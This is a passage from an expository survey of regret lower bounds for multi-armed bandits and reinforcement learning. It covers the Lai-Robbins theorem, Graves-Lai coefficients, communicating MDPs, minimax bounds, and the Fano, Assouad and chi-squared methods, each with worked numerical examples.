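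The same cancellation works in a Markov decision process. In *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes*, Boone and Maillard (2025) write the KL divergence of a history as a sum over state-action pairs. Each pair contributes its expected number of visits times the sum of two KL divergences, one between the two reward distributions and one between the two next-state distributions. Suppose that an action leads to a certain state with probability 0.5 in one environment and 0.6 in the other, and that its reward is normal with variance 1 and has mean 0 in one environment and 0.2 in the other. The next state contributes 0.0204 per visit and the reward contributes 0.02, so a hundred expected visits contribute about 4.

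### The Lai-Robbins theorem

Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins asked in 1985 how much regret a learner must have in one given environment. To exclude learners that do well in only some environments, such as the always-left learner, they required the learner to be consistent. A learner is consistent on a class of environments if, in every environment of the class and for every α > 0, the expected number of plays of each suboptimal arm grows more slowly than T^α. This condition allows growth like log T but rules out growth like √T.

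Let μ* be the mean of the best arm, and suppose that the class allows each arm's distribution to vary independently of the others. For a suboptimal arm a, let d_a be the smallest value (strictly, the infimum) of KL(P_a‖Q_a) over all distributions Q_a in the class with a mean above μ*. For every consistent learner,

**E[N_a(T)] is at least (1/d_a) log T, to leading order as T grows,**

and so the regret is at least (Σ_a Δ_a/d_a) log T to leading order, where Δ_a is the gap of arm a.

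Lai and Robbins proved this for families of distributions with a single parameter, and Apostolos Burnetas and Michael Katehakis extended it in 1996 to families with several. Garivier and colleagues removed the remaining technical conditions on the class and shortened the proof to a few lines:

1. Construct an alternative environment by changing only arm a, from P_a to some Q_a with a mean above μ*. Arm a is now the best arm.
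2. The other arms contribute nothing to the divergence decomposition, so KL(P‖Q) = E_P[N_a(T)] KL(P_a‖Q_a).
3. When play is over, pick one of the T rounds uniformly at random, and let A be the event that the learner played arm a in that round. The probability of A is p = E_P[N_a(T)]/T in the true environment and q = E_Q[N_a(T)]/T in the alternative. By the data-processing inequality, KL(P‖Q) ≥ kl(p, q), where kl(p, q) is the KL divergence between coins with heads probabilities p and q.
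4. Expanding the definition gives kl(p, q) ≥ (1 − p) log(1/(1 − q)) − log 2. This drops the term p log(1/q), which is never negative, and uses the fact that p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p) is never below −log 2.
5. Arm a is suboptimal in the true environment, so p tends to 0 by consistency. In the alternative all the other arms are suboptimal, so the learner plays them fewer than T^α times in total once T is large. Hence 1 − q < T^(α−1), and log(1/(1 − q)) is at least (1 − α) log T.
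6. Together these steps give E_P[N_a(T)] KL(P_a‖Q_a) ≥ (1 − α) log T to leading order. This holds for every α > 0 and every permitted Q_a. Letting α tend to 0 and choosing the Q_a with the smallest divergence proves the theorem.

The logarithm comes from step 5. Wrongly dismissing arm a in the alternative would cause regret proportional to T, so the learner must keep the probability of this mistake to roughly 1/T, which takes about log T units of evidence. If the condition on the learner were weaker and allowed √T wrong plays in the alternative, the same proof would require only half as many plays of arm a.

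### Why the cheapest alternative sets the constant

Every environment in which arm a would be best gives a lower bound on the number of plays of a. The bound is highest for the environment that is hardest to distinguish from the true one, which is the one with the smallest KL divergence per play. When rewards are 0 or 1, that environment raises arm a's probability of a reward of 1 from μ_a to just above μ*, so d_a = kl(μ_a, μ*).

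An alternative environment could also make arm a the best by lowering the mean reward of the current best arm. Such an alternative does not force logarithmic regret, because a consistent learner already plays the current best arm in almost every round and so gathers evidence against the alternative without adding regret.

This example has three arms with payout probabilities 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The last two columns give the leading term at T = 10,000, where log T is 9.21.

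| Arm | Gap | d_a | Gap / d_a | Plays | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.0204 | 4.90 | 451 | 45.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.0811 | 2.47 | 114 | 22.7 |

The constant for this environment is 4.90 + 2.47 = 7.37. The better of the two suboptimal arms accounts for more of the regret, because halving the gap divides d_a by about four. For rewards between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality gives d_a ≥ 2Δ_a², so each arm contributes at most 1/(2Δ_a) to the constant. The constant grows without limit as the gaps shrink. This is compatible with a worst-case bound of order √T, because the worst-case gap shrinks as T grows, whereas the environment here stays fixed.

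If the best arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 1, no arm with rewards of 0 or 1 can beat it, so no confusing alternative exists and the theorem gives no positive bound. It also gives no positive bound if every better distribution in the class has infinite KL divergence from P_a.

Lai and Robbins also constructed learners that attain their constant. KL-UCB and Thompson sampling attain it too. KL-UCB plays the arm with the highest mean still plausible given its rewards. Thompson sampling, which dates back to Thompson's 1933 article, draws a value for each arm's mean from the current posterior distribution and plays the arm with the highest draw.

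### Nearly linear at first, logarithmic later

The theorem describes the limit of large T and can be badly misleading for smaller T. Suppose two arms have payout probabilities 0.5 and 0.49, so d_a is 0.0002. At T = 625, the leading term is about 32,000 plays of the worse arm, or about fifty times the number of rounds. It stays above the number of rounds until T is about 54,500.

Garivier and colleagues prove bounds that hold at every T. One of them covers any learner that, in every environment of the class, plays each best arm at least as often on average as random choice would, which means T/K times when there are K arms. Keep p and q from the proof above. Arm a is best in the alternative, so q ≥ 1/K. If p is at least 1/K there is nothing to prove. Otherwise a version of Pinsker's inequality that is sharper for small probabilities gives

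kl(p, q) ≥ kl(p, 1/K) ≥ (K/2)(1/K − p)².

The divergence of the history is at most (T/K) KL(P_a‖Q_a), since p is below 1/K. Rearranging and choosing the cheapest alternative gives

**E[N_a(T)] ≥ (T/K)(1 − √(2T d_a)).**

For T up to 1/(8d_a), the learner therefore plays arm a at least T/(2K) times on average, half as often as if it chose arms at random. With payout probabilities of 0.5 and 0.49, this phase lasts at least 625 rounds, and by then the learner has played the worse arm at least 156 times on average. Regret grows almost linearly during this phase because the learner has too little evidence to do much better than guess.

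This guaranteed phase does not get longer as the number of arms grows, although a learner with more arms must spread its plays more thinly. Another of their bounds corrects this by counting the plays of all suboptimal arms together. It assumes the learner treats identical best arms alike and plays the best arms at least as often when the other arms get worse. For seven arms with payout probabilities from 0.043 to 0.05, the bound on the worst arm alone covers 231 rounds, while the collective bound covers 1,619. In their simulations of Thompson sampling, the linear phase probably lasted longer than the single-arm bound guarantees.

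After a transition phase, the learner knows the arms well and plays suboptimal ones only to confirm their ranking. Garivier and colleagues prove that, for many common classes of rewards and for learners whose regret is logarithmic throughout the class, E[N_a(T)] is at least (log T)/d_a minus a term of order log log T. Junya Honda and Akimichi Takemura had already found a correction of the same order in an upper bound for bounded rewards, so the order is correct. In applications with many arms, the learner may reach the horizon before the logarithmic phase begins.

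### When one action is informative about another

The Lai-Robbins constant is a sum over arms because each arm's distribution can change without affecting the others. In a structured problem, the arms share unknown parameters or obey a common constraint, so playing one arm reveals something about another. Todd Graves and Lai dealt with this case in 1997. The divergence decomposition still applies, but an alternative can change several arms at once, and evidence from all of them counts towards the log T that the learner needs.

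Write c_a log T for the number of plays of action a. The smallest possible constant is then the solution of an optimisation problem:

**minimise Σ_a c_a Δ_a, subject to Σ_a c_a KL(P_a‖Q_a) ≥ 1 for every alternative environment.**

Wagenmaker and Foster (2023), in *Instance-Optimality in Interactive Decision Making*, call the solution the Graves-Lai coefficient. It is the least regret, per unit of log T, that a learner who knew the true environment must incur to gather enough evidence to rule out every alternative. If the set of actions is finite and the best action is unique, some learner attains it as T tends to infinity.

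In *Lipschitz Bandits*, Magureanu, Combes and Proutiere (2014) work out a case in which the arms are points on a line and any two payout probabilities differ by at most L times the distance between the arms. The learner knows L. The most confusing alternative for arm k raises its mean to the best mean, μ*, and raises the mean of any other arm only as far as the constraint requires.

In a small example with L = 1, three arms are at positions 0, 0.4 and 0.5, with payout probabilities 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4. An alternative that raises the second arm to 0.6 must also raise the third to at least 0.5, because they are only 0.1 apart. Each play of the second arm provides kl(0.4, 0.6) = 0.0811 of evidence against this alternative, and each play of the third provides kl(0.4, 0.5) = 0.0201. The alternative for the third arm is symmetric. The best solution plays both arms equally often, with c = 1/(0.0811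 + 0.0201) = 9.88. The regret constant is 2 × 0.2 × 9.88 = 3.95, compared with 4.93 if the arms were unrelated.

The coefficient leaves out the regret incurred while learning which actions to explore. Wagenmaker and Foster illustrate this with a bandit that has A ordinary arms and N additional arms that give no reward. Playing an additional arm returns the index of an ordinary arm. One additional arm returns the index of the best ordinary arm most of the time, and the others return an index at random. A learner that knew which additional arm was informative would need to play it only a constant number of times per unit of log T. The coefficient is therefore bounded by a constant, whereas with the ordinary arms alone it would grow like A/Δ. But the learner has to find the informative arm first, which in the worst case takes a number of plays proportional to N. The regret from this search does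 not grow with T, so it disappears from the limit, but it can dominate at any realistic horizon.

The problem is severe in reinforcement learning, where the number of policies is exponential in the number of states because a policy chooses an action separately in each state. According to Wagenmaker and Foster, earlier algorithms did not reach the optimal constant until T was doubly exponential in the number of states. They give an algorithm whose additional regret at finite T is polynomial in the size of the problem.

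### Exploring a Markov decision process

In a Markov decision process with no final round, the natural benchmark is the highest long-run average reward per round, g*. Regret over T rounds is Tg* minus the expected reward collected. It equals, up to a bounded error, the expected sum of the gaps of the actions taken. The gap of an action in a state is the long-term loss from taking it once and then acting optimally.

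Burnetas and Katehakis found the constant in 1997 for processes in which every policy keeps returning to every state. The bound is again a sum with one term for each suboptimal state-action pair. Each term is the pair's gap divided by the smallest KL divergence of any change to the pair's rewards or transitions that would make the action optimal.

Boone and Maillard found a lower bound for the much wider class of communicating processes, in which some policy leads from any state to any other in finite expected time. Marcus Hutter's heaven-and-hell environment is not communicating, since nothing leads out of hell. Their confusing alternatives satisfy three conditions:

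- They agree with the true process wherever an optimal policy keeps returning.
- They share no optimal policy with the true process.
- The true process is absolutely continuous with respect to them.

One of their examples has two rings of five states. The average reward per step is 2 on the inner ring and 1 on the outer ring, and rewards are normal with variance 1. In an alternative process, the outer ring's average reward is 2.1. A learner that stayed on the inner ring could never distinguish the two processes. Each step on the outer ring contributes 1.1²/2 = 0.605 to the KL divergence between them, so a consistent learner must take at least 1.65 log T such steps to leading order. At T = 10,000 that is about 15 steps, each of which adds 1 to the expected regret.

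Unlike a bandit learner, this learner must reach the right state before it can take a given action. Boone and Maillard therefore add a navigation constraint to the optimisation problem, which requires the exploration rates to give each state as many arrivals as departures. A process with two states and rewards of 0 or 1 shows the effect of this constraint. Staying in state 1 gives a reward of 1 with probability 2/3. Moving to state 2 gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/3, and moving back does so with probability 2/3. A round trip therefore earns 1/3 less on average than staying in state 1 for two rounds.

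- Without the navigation constraint, the learner could repeat the move back from state 2 as often as it liked. That move has a gap of zero, so the learner would know its payout for free. An alternative would have to raise the payout of the outward move from 1/3 to 2/3, which has a KL divergence of 0.231. The constant would be (1/3)/0.231, or about 1.4.
- In reality, every move back requires a move out. An alternative can then raise both payouts by smaller amounts, to about 0.54 and 0.80, which has a total KL divergence of only 0.130 per round trip. The constant is (1/3)/0.130, or about 2.6.

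Boone and Maillard prove that it is coNP-hard even to check whether a given set of exploration rates is sufficient, so no fast method exists unless there are also fast methods for a large family of problems widely believed to have none. The proof uses the knapsack problem, in which one must choose items with a high total value without exceeding a weight limit. Each item becomes an optional change to the process. Its value determines how much the change adds to the average reward, and its weight determines how much the change adds to the KL divergence. The knapsack problem has a solution exactly when the exploration fails to rule out some confusing alternative.

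Computing the constant is even harder. The hardness proofs rely on classes that allow each change only in full or not at all, and Boone and Maillard leave open whether the difficulty remains when the class is convex, which allows intermediate changes. In bandits and in the processes that Burnetas and Katehakis studied, the constraints separate and the difficulty does not arise.

Boone (2025), in *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes*, nevertheless gives an algorithm whose regret matches the bound to leading order under mild conditions on the class. The bound's constant can jump when the process changes very slightly, so a learner cannot simply compute it from an estimated process, however accurate the estimate. The algorithm therefore uses a smoothed version of the calculation.

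### Bounded regret

Prior knowledge can exclude every confusing alternative that the learner could rule out only by playing a suboptimal arm. Bubeck, Perchet and Rigollet (2013), in *Bounded regret in stochastic multi-armed bandits*, consider two arms when the learner knows the best mean and the gap Δ, but not which arm is better. If the best mean is 0, the other is −Δ. Knowing the best mean rules out any environment where the worse arm's mean is raised above 0. The two means could still be swapped, but the best arm's mean would then be −Δ instead of 0, and the learner can test for this by playing that arm, which adds no regret.

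Their policy plays each arm once. After that, if at least one arm has an average reward above −Δ/2, it plays the arm with the higher average. Otherwise it plays both arms once more. When rewards are normal with variance at most 1, or lie in an interval of length at most 2, the regret is at most Δ + 16/Δ at every horizon. To prove this, they count the plays of the worse arm:

1. The initial play adds 1.
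2. The policy may play the worse arm because its average is above −Δ/2. After t plays this has probability at most exp(−tΔ²/8), and these probabilities sum to at most 8/Δ².
3. The policy may play the worse arm because both averages are at or below −Δ/2. The better arm's average must then be too low by at least Δ/2, which adds at most another 8/Δ² by the same calculation.

Multiplying the total by Δ gives the bound, which is 80.2 when Δ = 0.2. For normal rewards with variance 1 and no prior knowledge of the means, the Lai-Robbins leading term is (2/Δ) log T. With the same Δ, it exceeds 80.2 at about T = 3,000 and keeps growing.

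The dependence on 1/Δ is unavoidable. Suppose the learner saw a normal reward with variance 1 from both arms in every round, which can only help it. The KL divergence between this environment and the one with the arms exchanged is then Δ² per round. By the Bretagnolle-Huber inequality, the larger of the regrets in the two environments is at least (Δ/4) Σ exp(−tΔ²), summed over t from 0 to T − 1. As T grows, this bound approaches a limit of at least 1/(4Δ).

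Knowing only the gap is not enough for bounded regret. Suppose that one arm always pays exactly 0 and the other has a normal reward with mean −Δ or Δ. The first arm reveals nothing, and each play of the second contributes (2Δ)²/2 = 2Δ² to the KL divergence. Let x be the expected number of plays of the second arm when its mean is −Δ. Bubeck and colleagues show that the larger of the two regrets is at least

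(Δ/2)[x + (T/4) exp(−2Δ²x)].

The first term accounts for the regret from exploring when the second arm is worse, and the second term for the regret from exploring too little when that arm is better. Minimising over x shows that the larger of the two regrets is at least log(TΔ²/2)/(4Δ). This bound holds for every policy, with no consistency condition.

Lai and Robbins had already shown that a learner who knows only the best mean can keep its regret bounded in each environment. But the learner cannot keep its regret within a fixed multiple of 1/Δ for all gaps Δ. For every policy and every T, Bubeck and colleagues find an environment with Δ at most 1 in which the regret is at least log(T/139)/(2Δ).

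### The danger of attaining the constant

Learners that attain the Lai-Robbins constant have low regret on average, but occasionally their regret is very large. Fan and Glynn (2023), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, study how the regret of a single run varies around its mean. For some reward distributions, including normal ones with a known variance, they prove that the probability of a regret above x is 1/x, up to factors that don't change the power of x. This holds for x from any fixed power of T up to a constant fraction of T.

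Suppose arm 1 has the higher mean μ₁ and arm 2 the lower mean μ₂, and d(m, μ) is the KL divergence between reward distributions with means m and μ. The proof considers another environment, in which arm 1 is bad.

1. Imagine that the mean of arm 1 is some m below μ₂. A learner that attains the constant would play arm 1 only about log T/d(m, μ₂) times and arm 2 in almost all other rounds.
2. In the true environment, arm 1 can by chance produce rewards that look as if its mean were m. Over that many plays, the probability of this is roughly exp(−d(m, μ₁) × log T/d(m, μ₂)), which is T raised to the power −d(m, μ₁)/d(m, μ₂).
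3. If it happens, the learner abandons arm 1 and its regret is proportional to T. Choosing the m that makes the ratio d(m, μ₁)/d(m, μ₂) smallest gives the strongest lower bound on the probability.

For normal rewards the ratio is (μ₁ − m)²/(μ₂ − m)², which approaches 1 as m becomes very negative. The probability of regret proportional to T is therefore about 1/T. Regret this large adds only a constant-order term to the mean, so expected regret can still be logarithmic, but it affects higher moments much more. The expected square of the regret grows at least roughly in proportion to T, rather than like (log T)².

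Regret has a lighter tail when rewards are 0 or 1, because an arm's average reward cannot fall below 0. The smallest ratio is log(1 − μ₁)/log(1 − μ₂), which is 1.79 when the arms' success probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. At T = 10,000, the corresponding event is that the better arm's first 18 or so rewards are all 0, which has a probability of about 7 in 100 million. The tail is still a power of T, and its exponent approaches −1 as the two arms become more alike.

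Learners tuned in this way also depend heavily on their assumptions. Fan and Glynn show that if KL-UCB is designed for normal rewards with a certain variance and the best arm's true variance is larger, expected regret can grow like a power of T, with an exponent that approaches 1 as the true variance increases. Correlation between successive rewards has a similar effect.

Extra exploration reduces these risks but increases the expected regret. If a UCB learner explores 1 + b times as much as the constant requires, the probability of a regret above x falls to about x^(−(1+b)) or less, and the expected regret is about 1 + b times as large. With b = 1 and T = 10,000, the expected regret roughly doubles, and the chance of regret proportional to T falls from around 1 in 10,000 to around 1 in 100 million.

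## Worst-case regret and many alternatives, from 1995 onward

Worst-case lower bounds cover every learner, so their proofs cannot assume consistency. But the hard environment may depend on both the learner and the horizon. In 1995, and in a fuller version in 2002, Peter Auer, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi, Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire proved that the minimax regret with K arms over T rounds grows at least like √(KT). They were studying bandits in which an adversary sets the rewards, but the proof needs only random rewards, so the bound also applies to stochastic bandits.

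### The least-played arm

Chi (2023), in *Multi-arm bandits*, gives a short proof for normal rewards with variance 1.

1. Fix a policy. In the base environment, arm 1 has mean Δ and the other K − 1 arms have mean 0.
2. Among those K − 1 arms, let j be the one that the policy plays least on average in the base environment. All the plays add up to T, so E[N_j(T)] is at most T/(K − 1).
3. The alternative environment raises the mean of arm j to 2Δ and changes nothing else. Arm j is now the best, and each play of any other arm loses at least Δ.
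4. Only arm j contributes to the divergence decomposition, and each play of it contributes (2Δ)²/2 = 2Δ². The KL divergence of the history is therefore at most 2Δ²T/(K − 1).
5. As in the two-environment regret inequality, the two regrets sum to at least ΔT/2 times the error sum of a test, here based on whether the policy plays arm j at least T/2 times. By the Bretagnolle-Huber inequality, this is at least (ΔT/4) exp(−2Δ²T/(K − 1)).
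6. This is largest at Δ = ½√((K − 1)/T), where the exponent is −½. The larger regret is at least half the sum:

**worst regret ≥ (e^(−1/2)/16) √((K − 1)T), or about 0.038 √((K − 1)T).**

With two arms, the gap is Δ = 1/(2√T). At T = 10,000 it is 0.005, so the means are 0.005 and 0 in the base environment and 0.005 and 0.01 in the alternative. Each play of the second arm adds 0.00005 to the KL divergence, so the total is at most 0.5, even if the learner plays only that arm. The regrets in the two environments sum to at least 7.6, so the larger one is at least 3.8.

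The factor K − 1 comes from step 2. A learner with many arms must play at least one of them rarely, and the proof improves that arm. The choice of alternative has to depend on the policy, because for any fixed arm, some learner plays it often and quickly detects the change.

The order √(KT) is exact. Koehler notes that UCB1, a standard algorithm, comes within a factor of √(log T) of it, and that MOSS removes this factor.

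### Averaging over all the arms

A slightly different argument gives a larger constant than 0.038. *On Lower Bounds for Regret in Reinforcement Learning* (Osband and Van Roy, 2016) compares the learner with an uninformed one, whose feedback reveals nothing about which arm is best. Averaged over which of the K arms is best, the uninformed learner plays the best arm in 1/K of the rounds. The divergence limits how much a real learner can improve on this fraction. The calculation below assumes normal rewards with variance 1.

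1. In the base environment all K arms have mean 0. Environment j raises the mean of arm j to ε.
2. The fraction N_j/T lies between 0 and 1, so its expected values in the base environment and in environment j differ by at most the total variation. By Pinsker's inequality and the divergence decomposition, this is at most (ε/2)√(E₀[N_j]), where E₀ is the expected value in the base environment.
3. Average over j. The mean of E₀[N_j] is exactly T/K, and the square root is concave, so the average fraction of rounds spent on the best arm is at most 1/K + (ε/2)√(T/K).
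4. The regret in environment j is ε times the number of rounds spent on other arms. Its average over j is at least εT(1 − 1/K − (ε/2)√(T/K)).
5. With ε = (1 − 1/K)√(K/T), this equals ½(1 − 1/K)²√(KT). At least one environment has regret this large.

| K, with T = 10,000 | Least-played arm | Average over arms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.8 | 17.7 |
| 10 | 11.4 | 128 |
| 100 | 37.7 | 490 |

When rewards are 0 or 1 and the probability of a 1 is either ½ or ½ + ε, the KL divergence per play is at most 4ε² for ε at most ¼. The same steps then give a regret lower bound of (1 − 1/K)²√(KT)/(4√2).

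The hard environments in both proofs change with T. In *Sharp Dichotomies for Regret Minimization in Metric Spaces*, Kleinberg and Slivkins (2008) ask when a single environment can force regret of order √T at infinitely many horizons. In their problem the arms are points in a space, and the mean rewards of two arms differ by at most the distance between them. They show that either, for every rate that grows faster than log T, some learner keeps its regret within that rate in each environment, or no learner achieves a rate slower than √T in all of them. The first case holds exactly when the space, with its limit points added, is compact and countable. The points 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, together with 0, form such a space, but the interval from 0 to 1 is uncountable and so belongs to the second case.

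### Markov decision processes with a large diameter

In 2010 Thomas Jaksch, Ronald Ortner and Peter Auer extended the argument to Markov decision processes. They proved a lower bound of order √(DSAT) on the worst-case regret for S states, A actions and T rounds. The diameter D is the expected travel time, under the fastest policy, between the two states hardest to connect.

Osband and Van Roy work through the two-state process behind the bound. Each round gives a reward of 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. From state 0, every action leads to state 1 with probability δ. From state 1, every action leads back to state 0 with probability δ, except for one, which lowers this probability to δ − ε.

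Suppose that δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.005, so D is 10. The average reward is 0.5 without the special action and 0.1/0.195 = 0.513 with it. Changing one probability by 0.005 raises the average reward by 0.0128 per round, because each fall into state 0 loses about five rounds' reward. But each use of the special action contributes only 0.000143 to the KL divergence, and the learner spends only about half its time in state 1, so the contribution is roughly 0.00007 per round. In a bandit with the same loss per round, with reward probabilities of 0.5 and 0.513, each informative play contributes 0.00033, over four times as much.

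The information available for a given loss per round is proportional to 1/D, so the learner needs D times as many rounds to find the special action, and the regret bound grows by a factor of √D. Joining about S/2 copies of the two-state process gives the factor S. The calculation needs a bound on the KL divergence between coins with small success probabilities δ and δ + ε, which Jaksch and colleagues showed is at most 2ε²/δ. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Learning Infinite-horizon Average-reward MDPs* (2021) uses the same bound for processes whose transition probabilities are linear in known features.

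In 2009, Peter Bartlett and Ambuj Tewari announced a lower bound proportional to a one-way version of the diameter, rather than to its square root. Osband and Van Roy show that the standard technique gives only the square root. They suspect that the original argument counts the same loss twice. A bad action in state 1 can reduce future reward by as much as D, but the learner loses that amount gradually, over about D rounds in state 0, so counting the full loss in every round would overstate the total.

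### Processes that restart

Many models of reinforcement learning divide time into episodes of H steps and return the learner to the start after each one. Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, gave the first complete proof of a √(H³SAT) bound for this case, where T now counts episodes and the transition probabilities may depend on the step. Their hard environments are a bandit in disguise:

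- The learner starts in a waiting state and may stay there for up to about H/3 steps.
- When it leaves, it moves down a tree. Each action leads to a fixed branch, so the learner can choose which leaf to reach.
- At the leaf, its action leads to a good state or a bad state with probability ½ each. The episode then stays there until the end, and the good state pays 1 per step once the waiting period is over.
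- For one combination of step, leaf and action, the probability of reaching the good state is ½ + ε.

Each combination is an arm, and each episode is one play, which yields a reward of order H or zero. There are roughly H × S × A arms, so the bandit bound gives the result, H√(HSAT). If the transition probabilities must be the same at every step, there are only about S × A arms, and the bound falls to √(H²SAT).

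One example has two actions, H = 30 and six states: the waiting state, the good and bad states, the root of the tree and two leaves. The learner can wait for up to 10 steps, so there are 10 × 2 × 2 = 40 arms, and the good state gives reward for 18 steps. At T = 10,000 episodes, the formula for rewards of 0 or 1 with K = 40 gives 106, and multiplying by 18 gives a regret of at least 1,913. The general theorem of Darwiche Domingues and colleagues, √(H³SAT)/(48√6), gives only 484, because it rounds the numbers of steps and leaves down to simple fractions of H and S.

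The moves down the tree and the rewards are deterministic, but they do not make the KL divergence infinite because they are identical in all the environments. Only the transition out of a leaf differs, and both of its outcomes have positive probability in every environment.

Darwiche Domingues and colleagues use the same environments to prove that, in the worst case, a learner needs on average at least (H³SA/(3456ε²)) log(1/δ) episodes to return a policy within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ.

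Lower bounds on regret are smaller when the learner has prior knowledge or the noise is low. When the learner already knows the transition probabilities and must learn only the losses, the classical bound is √(HSAT), where S is the total number of states across all steps. In *Data- and Variance-dependent Regret Bounds for Online Tabular MDPs*, Li, Tsuchiya and Yamanishi (2026) prove a lower bound of order √(SAVT), where V measures the variance of the losses the learner encounters.

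### The same construction in continuous spaces

The method is still used. In *Minimax Regret for Sobolev Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026), Hu and Simchi-Levi determined how fast regret must grow when states and actions are continuous, with dimensions d_S and d_A, and the rewards and transition probabilities are smooth functions of both. A parameter ν measures the smoothness.

Their hard environments contain bumps of height ε and width w. Each bump makes a small region of actions slightly better, by raising the probability that the next state lies in the half of the state space with higher rewards. Two constraints determine how harmful the bumps can be:

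- A tall, narrow bump is not smooth. With n bumps, the height can be at most of order w^ν/√n.
- Around each state there are about w^(−d_A) separate regions of actions. After N visits, the learner has tried a typical region N w^(d_A) times, and each try provides evidence of order ε². It cannot find the bump until Nε²w^(d_A) is about 1.

The second constraint comes from the bandit calculation with w^(−d_A) arms. If every episode begins in the same state, there is one bump and N = T. Setting ε = w^ν and solving for w gives regret of order T^((ν + d_A)/(2ν + d_A)). If the starting states spread over the whole space, the learner must find about w^(−d_S) bumps with only Tw^(d_S) visits near each. The bumps must then be lower, and the exponent of T becomes (ν + d_A + 3d_S/2)/(2ν + d_A + 2d_S).

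With ν = 1 and one dimension each for states and actions, the exponent is 0.667 for a single state and 0.7 when the states are spread out, so spreading them is worse for the learner. With three action dimensions, the exponents are 0.8 and 0.786, so a single state is worse. Hu and Simchi-Levi give an algorithm whose regret matches the larger exponent up to logarithmic factors. The rewards in their construction are deterministic and the same in every environment. The unknown transitions have densities between ½ and 3/2, so every likelihood ratio is bounded.

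### Fano's inequality: naming one environment among many

A proof that compares two environments at a time uses only the difficulty of telling those two apart, whereas Fano's inequality uses the difficulty of picking the right environment out of M. Let P₁, …, P_M be the distributions of the data in these environments.

1. Draw an environment at random, each with probability 1/M, and generate the data from it. Let p be the probability that a guess based on the data names the right environment.
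2. In a second experiment, the data come from the average distribution P̄ whichever environment was drawn. The data are then useless, and the guess is right with probability 1/M.
3. The KL divergence between the two experiments is the average of KL(P_i‖P̄). By the data-processing inequality, it is at least the coin divergence kl(p, 1/M). Expanding this as in the Lai-Robbins proof shows that it is at least p log M − log 2.
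4. For any reference distribution Q, the average of KL(P_i‖Q) equals the average of KL(P_i‖P̄) plus KL(P̄‖Q). Replacing P̄ with Q can therefore only increase the average. This gives

**p ≤ (average of KL(P_i‖Q) + log 2) / log M.**

The average divergence can grow like log M before the guess becomes reliable. Suppose a learner chooses among 1,000 arms and sees every arm's reward after each round. The rewards are normal with variance 1, and one unknown arm has mean ε while the others have mean 0. If Q is the case where all means are 0, each KL divergence after T rounds is Tε²/2. With T = 10,000 and ε = 0.0186, this is 1.73, about a quarter of log 1,000. By Fano's inequality, the learner picks the right arm with probability at most 0.35 in any round, so its regret is at least 0.65 × 0.0186 × 10,000, or about 121. With K arms, the bound grows like √(T log K).

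For a bandit learner, which sees only the reward of the arm it plays, Fano's inequality gives a lower bound far below the true worst-case regret. The inequality uses KL(P_j‖Q), so the divergence decomposition counts the plays of arm j in environment j, where a successful learner plays it almost all the time. The count can be close to T, and the bound is no better than √(T log K). The proofs of the √(KT) bound take the divergence in the other order, so they count plays in the base environment, where no learner can play every arm often. With 1,000 arms and T = 10,000, averaging over the arms gives a lower bound of 1,578, compared with 121 from Fano's inequality.

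Fano's inequality works well when the amount of data does not depend on which alternative is true. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) applies a related result by the statistician Alexandre Tsybakov to learning a policy from N demonstrations. Because the demonstrations are independent, the average divergence from a reference policy is N times the average for one demonstration.

### Assouad's method: many small decisions

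Patrice Assouad's method covers problems that consist of many separate decisions. Suppose the environment depends on m unknown signs, each + or −, so that there are 2^m possible environments, and each wrongly guessed sign adds a fixed loss.

1. Pair up the environments that differ only in the first sign. In each pair, the two probabilities of guessing that sign wrongly sum to at least one minus the total variation between the two distributions.
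2. Averaged over all the environments, the probability of getting the first sign wrong is therefore at least ½(1 − TV), where TV is the largest total variation in any such pair.
3. The same holds for the other signs. Adding them up gives

**average number of wrong signs ≥ (m/2)(1 − TV).**

Each comparison involves only two neighbouring environments, so the divergence stays small however many signs there are. Consider 100 separate two-armed bandits with 100 rounds each and payout probabilities of ½ + Δ/2 and ½ − Δ/2. Each bandit's sign determines which arm is better. By the earlier two-arm calculation, the average regret in each bandit is at least √100/16 = 0.625, so the total is at least 62.5. The lower bound for one such bandit with all 10,000 rounds is only 6.25. In general, the lower bound for m bandits sharing T rounds equally is √(mT)/16.

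*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same structure for learning from previously collected data, with the unknown signs belonging to the states of a Markov decision process. Each environment corresponds to a vector with one entry per state, and the KL divergence between two environments is a sum over states. States where the two vectors agree contribute nothing to the sum.

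### Chi-squared and mixtures

Fano's inequality still measures each alternative separately. The average of many alternatives can be much closer to a base distribution than any one of them, because their differences from it partly cancel. The statistician Yuri Ingster used the chi-squared divergence to exploit this cancellation in his work on detecting weak signals.

Let P₀ be the base distribution and P̄ the average, or mixture, of P₁ to P_M. If a test cannot distinguish P̄ from P₀, then for at least one i it cannot reliably distinguish P_i from P₀, since its error under P̄ is the average of its errors under the alternatives. Write L_i for the likelihood ratio P_i/P₀. The likelihood ratio of the mixture is the average of the L_i, and squaring an average gives a double sum:

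**1 + χ²(P̄‖P₀) = (1/M²) Σ_i Σ_j E₀[L_i L_j].**

One plus the chi-squared divergence of a mixture is an average over pairs of environments, and the term for each pair usually has a simple formula. KL has no such expansion, because the logarithm of an average does not split into a sum.

Suppose an observer sees d = 1,000 independent normal values with variance 1. Under P₀, all the means are 0. Under P_i, the i-th value has mean μ = √(ln 100) ≈ 2.15.

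- If i and j are different, L_i and L_j depend on different values. They are independent, each with mean 1, so the pair contributes 1.
- If i = j, the pair contributes E₀[L_i²] = exp(μ²) = 100.

Of the million pairs, 1,000 are of the second kind, so χ² = (100 − 1)/1,000 = 0.099. The total variation between the mixture and P₀ is therefore at most ½√0.099 = 0.157, and every test has an error sum of at least 0.84.

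Comparing P₀ with one alternative at a time misses this. The KL divergence is μ²/2 = 2.3 for each alternative, so Pinsker's inequality gives an upper bound of 1.07 on the total variation, which is useless because total variation never exceeds 1. Each alternative can be distinguished from P₀ on its own, since a tester who knew which value to examine would have an error sum of 0.28. Without knowing where to look, the tester would find the shift hard to notice, because the largest of 1,000 unshifted values is typically around 3.2.

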